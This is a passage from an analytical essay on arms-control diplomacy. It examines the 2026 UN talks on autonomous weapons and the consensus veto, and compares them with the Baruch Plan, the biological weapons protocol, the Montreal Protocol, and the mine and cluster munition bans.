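Other reports support the main points of Løvold's account. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said some delegations, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and that everyone then agreed on another verb. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* confirms the word "elaborate" and the 2028 deadline. A News reports that the experts may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, so the final text left the instrument's legal status open. The hour-by-hour sequence and the remarks Løvold heard in the corridors come only from his account.

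Løvold blames Russia and the United States together, whereas the diplomats who spoke to *The Guardian* accused the Russian delegation of stalling and acting in bad faith, and said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Both governments also settled for less than they had sought, contrary to Løvold's claim. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, but accepted two years and left open whether the result would be binding. Russia had said in September that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, but it accepted a mandate to write an instrument. Both kept the power to block whatever the group produces.

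### The case for each position

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written for people who decide what to attack. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Both are hard if nobody can predict what a weapon will strike. The Red Cross therefore wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, with limits on the rest. Austria argued in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open.

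The United States replied that these questions needed more time. It wanted the experts to work out how existing law applies, with more sessions each year and smaller groups for legal and technical problems. Governments would also voluntarily share information about how they keep their weapons lawful. The best argument for this approach is that the countries building the weapons might follow guidance they helped to write, while a treaty they rejected would not bind them. The technology is also changing quickly, which the American delegate gave as one reason it had taken so long to agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

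Existing law is harder to rely on because governments disagree about what it requires. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria and Pakistan think the law already implies that people must exercise judgement and control over autonomous weapons. The United States considers judgement and control a useful way of complying with the law, but not a legal requirement. Guidance could narrow this disagreement, but a government that rejected the stricter reading would still be free to act on its own.

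Russia took a clearer position in September, when its delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused in war. If they prove more accurate than soldiers, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But this is as much an argument for careful restrictions as for none, and Russia opposed restrictions as well as a ban.

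China's position has been harder to determine. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the supporters of new law, but only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave it free to develop them. In September 2026 its delegate supported developing rules within the convention and wanted the parties to agree on the next step by consensus. China was reportedly open to a new protocol, yet it abstained on the resolutions of 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining lets China avoid opposing a popular cause without making a commitment that might limit its own weapons later.

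Nakamitsu and Thoni both called the outcome a "significant achievement", and Nakamitsu stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners found that description hard to accept, since the United Nations secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The mandates do show some progress. In 2021 the experts were supposed to consider possible measures, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to write the instrument itself. But those changes took five years, and none of the mandates committed anyone to a treaty.

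### What the veto changed

The last 90 minutes provide the strongest evidence that the consensus rule made a difference. Løvold mentions only Russian objections to the text on the screen at 2:00 on Saturday. If the other delegations would have accepted that text, one government's veto removed the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have survived under almost any voting rule.

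The earlier concessions were more important because they removed the commitment to a binding treaty, which the United States and Israel opposed as well as Russia. According to *The Guardian*, so did South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany, which preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of these governments were flexible about the process. France, for instance, had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. But even if Russia had given way on Friday night, there would still have been no consensus for a treaty.

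With majority voting, the treaty's supporters could probably have started negotiations and might have adopted a protocol a few years later. A protocol without Russia and the United States might still have been worthwhile, but it would not have restrained the Russian or American weapons that most worried many of its supporters.

The majority could also have started negotiations through the General Assembly, but in 2024 it chose not to, partly because the United States objected. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states still considered the convention the best forum for the time being. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but warned in September 2026 against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention brings together states with different security interests and technical abilities. India, South Korea and Japan also valued the presence of the major military powers. Many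 governments, then, accepted the veto to keep these powers in the talks. This resembles the behaviour Scharpf found in West Germany, where officials sought near-unanimity even when the law let a majority decide.

Russia had the opposite reason to stay. Its delegate called the convention the best possible platform and said that discussing the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive. In March 2026 the experts' chair had warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed, according to Le Poidevin's report for Reuters. A weak mandate reduces that risk because governments that still hope for a treaty within the convention have less reason to leave. That may be why Russia accepted a mandate at all, though its delegates did not say so.

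Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he could not accept negotiations of any kind because he had no instructions from Moscow to do so, but other delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic. Even if it was true, it was not the kind of domestic obstacle that Putnam described, because his instructions came from the same government that had opposed new restrictions in September. Moscow had also known for weeks that the conference would discuss a negotiating mandate.

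Russia also made its demand about observers at the meetings on mines and explosive remnants, so it would probably have held up the review conference even if autonomous weapons had not been on the agenda. This weakens the case for campaigners' suspicion that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" is stronger evidence of its motives than the fight over observers, because that objection concerned the treaty itself.

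### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the convention's First Review Conference adopted by consensus a protocol against blinding laser weapons. The protocol bans states from using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone else. It does not cover lasers that might blind someone incidentally while measuring the distance to a target, disabling optical equipment, or doing other jobs.

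The convention's members have since agreed on amended rules on mines, in 1996, and a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The consensus rule has therefore not prevented all binding agreements, though reports that the convention has adopted no new law on weapons for 30 years are roughly right if they mean bans on new types of weapon.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers required armies to give up much less than supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons were asking for in 2026. Lasers that permanently blind soldiers are useful, but armies have many other ways to disable an enemy, and the protocol let them keep rangefinders and other military lasers. Autonomy can be added to many kinds of weapon, and it may allow a drone to keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link. A government that accepted strict limits on autonomy could lose an advantage across much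 of its arsenal.

The ban on blinding lasers was also easier to define because it depended on what a weapon was designed to do. Governments could separate the forbidden lasers from the ones they wanted to keep. The experts discussing autonomous weapons needed three years to agree on a description of them, and still had not decided which to ban and which to regulate.

Timing also helped the ban on blinding lasers, because governments agreed to it before armies had come to depend on the weapons. Military planners are harder to persuade once they have seen a weapon work in a war. By November 2026, reports of autonomous weapons were coming from Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though Africanews noted that they were not yet in widespread use.

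The most important difference may have been the attitude of the major powers. The United States had been reluctant to accept a ban on blinding lasers, but in September 1995 it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the protocol followed a few weeks later. In 2026 the United States still opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and Russia was fighting a war in which they might be useful.

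The 1995 conference provides a second comparison. The same governments that banned blinding lasers also discussed landmines that autumn, but failed to agree on stricter rules. The decision rule and the relations between the major powers were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the different outcomes. A more plausible explanation is that governments had more to lose from restricting mines, which many armies held in large stocks and relied on for defence.

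A defender of the veto explanation could object that the rule has changed in practice. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the convention has gradually changed from an "aspiration" to a requirement for any action. Governments may have felt more pressure not to block agreement in 1995. The convention also had far fewer parties then, although on Tsebelis's account additional members matter only if their views are more extreme than those of existing members.

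The laser protocol shows that a consensus rule need not cause deadlock when the powerful members can accept an agreement. But governments had a veto in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened in 2026 without one. The 2026 deadlock required both the consensus rule and objectors willing to use their veto, and Russia could not have stopped a majority vote. The rule mainly determined whether the other governments could start negotiating a treaty under the convention, but the leading military powers would still have decided whether the treaty restrained them.

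## Whether inspection and compensation can break a deadlock: atomic energy, biological weapons and the ozone layer

Russia or the United States might have joined a treaty with different terms, but a different voting rule would not have made either join one it disliked. Inspectors can reassure a government that fears others will cheat, and money or technology can compensate one that expects to lose from the treaty. The atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the biological weapons talks of the 1990s both centred on inspection, and both failed. The treaty that protects the ozone layer relied more on compensation and trade restrictions, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

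### Atomic energy

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and nine of the other members came to support its proposals. The Soviet Union, which in August 1945 had launched a crash programme to build its own bomb, had only Poland on its side.

The commission's scientists reported that most of the steps in producing atomic energy for peaceful purposes are also steps towards a bomb. A country could therefore obey a ban on weapons for years and still be close to having one. American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had already concluded that inspectors alone could not solve this problem. Their plan of March 1946, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, would have given an international authority control of the world's uranium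 and of every dangerous plant. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the consultants estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other governments that long to respond.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and proposed that no Security Council member could veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that put disarmament first.

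| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of it | States ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Later steps | The United States hands over its plants and gives up its bombs, at dates still to be negotiated | States agree on a system of supervision |
| Punishment | The Security Council decides, without a veto | Each state punishes violators under its own laws, and the Council keeps its veto |

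Each plan asked the other side to take the biggest risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium before the United States gave up any bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey, having learned Soviet secrets and given up little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

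The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs within three months, with no certainty that an agreement on control would follow. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army.

Even two governments that both wanted control could have stalled here if neither was confident that the other would follow. If each valued a working control system at 3, the existing situation at 1, and moving first without a response at 0, it would move first only if it thought the chance of the other following was greater than one in three. Inspection could not provide that confidence, because admitting inspectors was the first move the Americans wanted from the Soviet Union.

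Governments can sometimes get round this problem by exchanging small concessions, so that neither side risks much at any one step. The American plan had stages, and Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser, thought the United States should define them clearly enough to make the plan acceptable. American negotiators promised that, once effective safeguards existed, their country would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had, but they never said when that would be. Some concessions are also hard to divide into small steps. If the Soviet Union revealed where its atomic plants were, it could not take the information back.

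Both sides made offers. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading the authority's plants around the world, so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed. It also proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of atomic research. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The following year the Soviet Union submitted 12 amendments to the majority's plan, which the commission rejected. At one point the delegates could not agree on what it meant to "destroy" a bomb, since the nuclear fuel inside would remain.

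On 30 December 1946, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. According to the Australian Delegation to the United Nations' *Cablegram UN1072* (1946), Gromyko objected that a ban on atomic weapons should come first and that the proposals on the veto amounted to revising the United Nations Charter. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the report "a historic agreement on major principles". But the report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

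The Council sent the matter back to the commission. The commission passed a second report in September 1947, again with ten votes, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed all three reports in the Council that summer, and the General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

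### Whether the atomic talks could have succeeded

Some accounts treat the talks as a missed chance. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, concluded after Hiroshima that the United States should bring the Soviet Union into the development of atomic energy as soon as possible. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that the two countries might well have reached an agreement if Washington had followed his approach. Wu also criticises the Americans for consulting Britain and Canada before they approached Moscow, which may have looked like a conspiracy, and for giving little thought to what the Soviet Union would need to accept an agreement.

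The quarrel over the veto, at least, was avoidable. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war against it whatever the Security Council's rules said. The United States therefore did not need the change Baruch was insisting on, which the Soviet Union strongly opposed.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspection of Soviet territory. Many American officials believed their monopoly would last for years and would help them in diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise concludes that neither Stalin nor Truman would compromise.

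Stalin's approval of inspection in November 1946 seems to contradict this. But in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested the change because the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting any mention of control. Holloway adds that Stalin's care over the wording does not mean he thought agreement possible or desirable.

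The Soviet bomb programme began ten months before Baruch spoke, so the flaws in his plan cannot have caused it. This favours the pessimists, though not conclusively, because the United States also kept making bombs while offering to give them up. In terms of the example above, the talks were a missed chance only if Stalin valued a control system at more than 1 and merely doubted that the Americans would follow him. Better diplomacy could then have reduced his doubts. If he valued it at less than 1, he would have refused even if he had trusted the Americans completely.

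Gromyko's own account, forty years later, is consistent with both views. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, but he also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no way to check that its members comply. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Under the protocol, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit some of these routinely and could also investigate suspicious outbreaks of disease.

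Most participants wanted a protocol of this kind. The United States doubted that it would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose its secrets. A third group, made up mostly of developing countries, wanted easier access to biotechnology in return for accepting inspection. The convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and these governments thought that Western export controls broke that promise.

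By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise text. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that on 23 and 24 July, governments speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks said this text should be the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the United States rejected it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) sets out the American reasons at length.

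His main argument was that biological facilities are harder to inspect than chemical ones. The chemicals needed for chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants, and inspectors can visit each one regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used to make weapons, and the United States alone had thousands of these, perhaps tens of thousands.

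Suppose a country has 10,000 such facilities, declares 500, and receives 50 visits a year. If it hid a weapons programme in one of the 10,000 at random, inspectors would have a 1 in 200 chance of visiting that facility in any year. If it chose an undeclared site, routine visits would never reach it. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced accurate or complete information.

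He also argued that visits would harm innocent companies. A factory's capacity can show competitors how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment can show how the owner keeps costs down. Companies could have hidden these details from inspectors, but hiding them might have made the companies look guilty. Mahley had similar worries about the American biodefence programme, which studies how to protect people against biological attack and was the largest that any participant had described.

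Delegations disagreed just as sharply over exports. The United States belonged to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could help a country make chemical or biological weapons. Mahley quoted a delegation that wanted all such arrangements dissolved once the protocol took effect. Others described trade and development commitments as "prices" for accepting inspection. He replied that the convention was a disarmament treaty and that the United States would never weaken its export controls.

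Supporters of the protocol accepted that it was imperfect. The former American negotiator James Leonard told Congress that July that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it, according to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Routine visits were not meant to find every secret laboratory, and other evidence could lead to investigations. A violator would at least have had to keep its weapons work out of every declared facility, which might have made cheating harder.

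The American decision ended the talks, but they may not have been as close to success as the count of 50 states suggests. The Acronym Institute reported that delegates suspected some governments of endorsing the text to score points, knowing that the United States was about to reject it. The quarrel over export controls could also have prevented consensus. Still, the United States was not holding out for better terms. It said it could not support the text "even with changes" and rejected the whole idea of a binding protocol. In December it proposed ending the negotiating process, and the uproar led governments to suspend the convention's review conference, as Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*.

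### The working group on biological weapons

Members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when a later review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group had seven topics to examine, including technical assistance and scientific developments (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). In 2025 its chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a working text that left out two proposed mechanisms, which he was discussing separately, according to CBW Events (2025). *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) describes only modest progress at a session in February 2026.

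By the end of August the group had settled much more. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the convention's support staff had marked 93.5 percent of the text green, meaning agreed, or yellow. The draft would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation and assistance, with a trust fund. This puts help for poorer members in the same package as the security measures, much as the developing countries had wanted in 2001.

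But the section on verification only lists what future discussions might cover, so governments are mostly agreeing to keep talking about the question they failed to settle in 2001. One of the passages still unresolved in August concerned restrictions on technology transfers, the old dispute over export controls.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests using the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise to share technology. The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026).

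### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and later joined Canada and the Nordic countries in calling for international cuts. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which would have let its factories keep increasing output because many had spare capacity. Developing countries had done little to cause the problem, and China and India expected to need many refrigerators.

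The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The Soviet Union could finish factories it had already started, and the European Community could meet its consumption limit as a single unit. Twenty-four countries and the Community signed on the first day, but China and India did not.

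The protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A 1990 amendment also banned exports of CFCs to these countries. A country that had not joined was exempt if it could prove that it met the protocol's limits.

In Barrett's ten-state example, when four states cooperate, a fifth gets 0.5 by joining and 1.2 by staying out. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each lost market lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.2. The fifth state then gets only 0.4 by staying out, so it does better by joining, and the incentive grows with each new member. But trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. If each member also loses 0.2 for every outsider it stops trading with, four members facing six outsiders lose 1.2 each, far more than the 0.2 they gain from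 the treaty. A state would then want to join only after seven others had. The Montreal Protocol avoided starting too small because it could not take effect until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

Trade restrictions alone might have antagonised poorer countries. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. Many still objected that they would have to pay for a problem others had created.

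In 1990 industrial countries therefore agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992.

Side payments often fail because neither side trusts the other to keep its promise, and the fund's rules reduced this problem. The fund paid for particular projects over many years, so donors did not have to pay everything in advance. Donors and recipients had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it, and a decision put to a vote needed a majority of each group. A developing country could also tell the other members that it had received too little help to comply, and they then had to consider what to do before treating it as a violator.

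Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without negotiating a new one. They must try for consensus first, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Under the 1987 rules, this majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest users. Since the 1990 amendment, it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind all members about six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

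Governments soon used this procedure, agreeing in 1990 to end most CFC use in industrial countries by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date up to 1996. In practice they have adopted such changes by consensus, so the majority rule has mattered mainly as a threat, if at all. Avoiding ratification probably helped more, since no parliament could delay the new limits.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. According to the 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic and around 2040 over most of the world. Governments have phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals that the treaty bans. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the most important of these chemicals, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to an average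 of about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012. Much of the remaining CFC-11 was leaking from old foam and equipment.

### How much of the success was luck

The treaty had several advantages that its negotiators did not create. The most important may be that the United States stood to gain even if no other country acted. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States had made the cuts, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values lives saved far in the future, but the estimated benefits were many times the cost. The United States had no comparable reason to give up the atomic bomb in 1946.

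Most of the world's CFCs also came from a few chemical companies. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies had the expertise to develop substitutes, and a worldwide limit would create a market for those substitutes and stop foreign competitors from undercutting them with cheaper CFCs. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986.

Companies found good substitutes partly by luck and partly because the treaty encouraged them to look. DuPont had cut back its research in the early 1980s, when it did not expect further regulation, and resumed it once limits seemed likely. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based products, or avoid the cleaning altogether. But the treaty could not produce a substitute for everything, and it worked more slowly when a chemical was harder to give up. Industrial countries were supposed to stop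 using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. American strawberry growers said they had no adequate alternative, and the United States obtained exemptions for more than a decade.

Scientists could also measure the damage. A British team reported a severe loss of ozone over the Antarctic in 1985, which alarmed the public. But scientists established that CFCs were responsible only around the time of the signing and shortly afterwards. Proof of harm therefore explains the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 better than it explains the original agreement, which governments reached while they were still uncertain.

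China and India's decisions to join are the best evidence that the treaty's design worked. The treaty became much stricter in 1990, which should have made them less willing to join, yet both joined within two years. The fund is the obvious explanation, but the trade restrictions were also about to become more costly for outsiders. Because these changes came at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

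### What inspection and payment can repair

Inspection helps most when it reveals cheating without revealing much else. CFCs mix into the air and last for decades, so new emissions can be detected without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

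Under an atomic energy agreement, inspectors would have had to go wherever the Soviet Union might hide a plant, which would have opened a secretive country to its main rival. The United States thought inspections under the draft protocol on biological weapons would reveal companies' secrets without showing whether a government was cheating. In both cases, more intrusive inspection would have given the objecting country more reason to object. Better technology could ease this problem by letting inspectors check one fact without seeing everything around it.

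Governments' attitudes to inspection can also change. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites under a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Inspection was no less intrusive than in Stalin's time, but Gorbachev, probably unlike Stalin, wanted an agreement.

Payment works when a government objects to the cost of a treaty and not to its purpose. China and India wanted affordable refrigerators, whether or not they used CFCs, so the fund could meet their objection by paying for the switch to substitutes. It has spent more than $4 billion since 1991, which is small compared with the benefits.

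Compensating countries for restraint is harder when they want the technology that the treaty is meant to control. A refrigerator factory that uses a safer chemical does not damage the ozone layer, but a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. In 2001, the developing countries that wanted an end to export controls were asking for equipment that the United States feared would spread biological weapons. Money or finished medicines would have avoided this problem, but would not have given those countries the industries they hoped to build.

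Compensation must also be worth more to a government than what it gives up. Stalin wanted the bomb for security against the United States, which was asking him to do without it, and shared power stations would not have made up for the loss of that security. An American security guarantee might have been closer to what he needed, but he would have had to trust the United States to honour it.

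## Whether a willing group should go ahead alone: mines, cluster munitions and export controls

When neither inspection nor money wins over a holdout, the other governments can go ahead without it. In 2021, after the weapons convention's review conference failed to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch suggested negotiating in a separate process or through the General Assembly, so that no single country could block the result. Opponents argue that a treaty without the main military powers restrains only the countries that least need restraining. Both sides can point to the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated separately after consensus talks failed to produce them.

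### Two treaties made elsewhere

In May 1996, after failing to agree the previous autumn, the convention's members adopted amended rules that still let armies use most antipersonnel mines. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted a complete ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. Austria wrote the draft. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo, where a two-thirds vote could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea. The others refused, so the United States did not join the 122 countries that signed the treaty.

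Cluster munitions followed a similar course. These weapons scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and some do not explode until a farmer or a child touches them. According to SIPRI's *Conventional Arms Control*, six members of the convention, including Austria, Mexico and Sweden, proposed a mandate in 2006 to negotiate a binding treaty. When the proposal failed, Norway started separate talks. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December. Norway's move also changed the talks within the convention. According to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, the United States reversed its position in 2007 and called for negotiations there.

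By November 2011 those negotiations had produced a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. Arms Control Today reported that the United States strongly backed it and that China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave it at least tacit support. None of these countries had joined the Oslo treaty. Ireland had, but according to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), it saw value in binding the states that would not join, provided the new rules were compatible with the full ban. The draft failed after more than 50 states declared that there was no consensus (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Bombs*, 2011).

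This time the supporters of the stronger treaty had blocked the weaker one, fearing that it would make newer cluster munitions respectable again. They may have been right, but they also gave up binding limits on the countries with the largest stockpiles. How much they gave up depends on how many weapons more than 30 years old those countries' armies would have kept without the weaker treaty.

### What members gave up and what outsiders did

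By 2025, 94 members of the Ottawa treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Greece and Ukraine still had stocks long after their deadlines. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Basic Background Information* (2026), the cluster munitions treaty has 112 members, and the 41 that declared stockpiles have destroyed all of them, a total of 1.5 million weapons containing 178.5 million smaller explosives. No government has been shown to have used cluster munitions while it belonged to the treaty.

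Campaigners also claim that the treaties changed how countries outside them behave, by making the weapons shameful. The United States is their best example. It had made and used antipersonnel mines for decades, but between the signing of the Mine Ban Treaty and late 2024 it transferred no banned mines, produced no new ones, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It also gave more money than any other country to clear mines. But the American moratorium on exporting mines dates from 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have started that restraint, though it may have helped to prolong it.

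The United States abandoned this restraint when mines looked useful in a war. President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use. American forces may have dropped mines in Iran in March 2026, according to the campaigners' report that year, which Common Dreams covered in *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

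Israel's record on cluster munitions is similar. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make them for the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, all outside the treaty. Since 2021, twenty countries outside the treaty have consistently voted for the annual United Nations resolution supporting it, though this requires little of them.

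None of this shows that keeping everyone in the convention would have worked better. Russia is bound by the mine rules of 1996, which the major military powers accepted because they left most mines legal. It has used mines extensively in Ukraine anyway, and Ukraine now has the worst contamination from any use of mines in decades, according to the campaigners' report quoted in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

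A country that gives up mines also protects its own civilians, even if no other country gives them up. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the Ottawa treaty. This is only rough evidence, because both countries have had civil wars and the figures include explosives other than mines. Afghanistan has joined the treaty and still had almost 500 casualties.

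### Russia's neighbours leave

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Via Baltica's *Lithuania* reports that the country's president had argued that the treaty limited its defences and made deterrence less effective. Twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty too. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) says that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". In April Finland also decided to leave the Ottawa treaty.

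Withdrawal from the Ottawa treaty takes six months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The treaty had 166 members before they left. It now has 162, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026.

A country at war cannot withdraw until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) says Ukraine has been making and using antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones.

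Poland finished destroying its stockpile in 2016. It now plans to buy almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the total the treaty's members had destroyed. Finland intends to start making one million in 2028. Poland's deputy defence minister told the Associated Press that his country would lay mines only when there was "a realistic threat of Russian aggression" (*Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, 2026). He also noted that Russia had never joined the treaty.

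A military threat does not fully explain who left. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. Euronews (2025) reported that when the ministers made their recommendation, Estonia's defence minister said his army saw no need for the mines and had no plans to acquire them, but that the region should decide together. Estonia seems to have left partly out of solidarity. Campaigners had warned that Lithuania's first exit could lead to others, and the timing is consistent with that. But all five countries were responding to the same war, so most of them might have left anyway.

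These governments had promised in peacetime to give up a weapon that Russia kept. The promise was easy to keep until they began to expect a war with Russia. As in the earlier games, Russia had always been able to refuse alone, but its neighbours now saw much more danger in being the side that had shown restraint.

### Making outsiders pay

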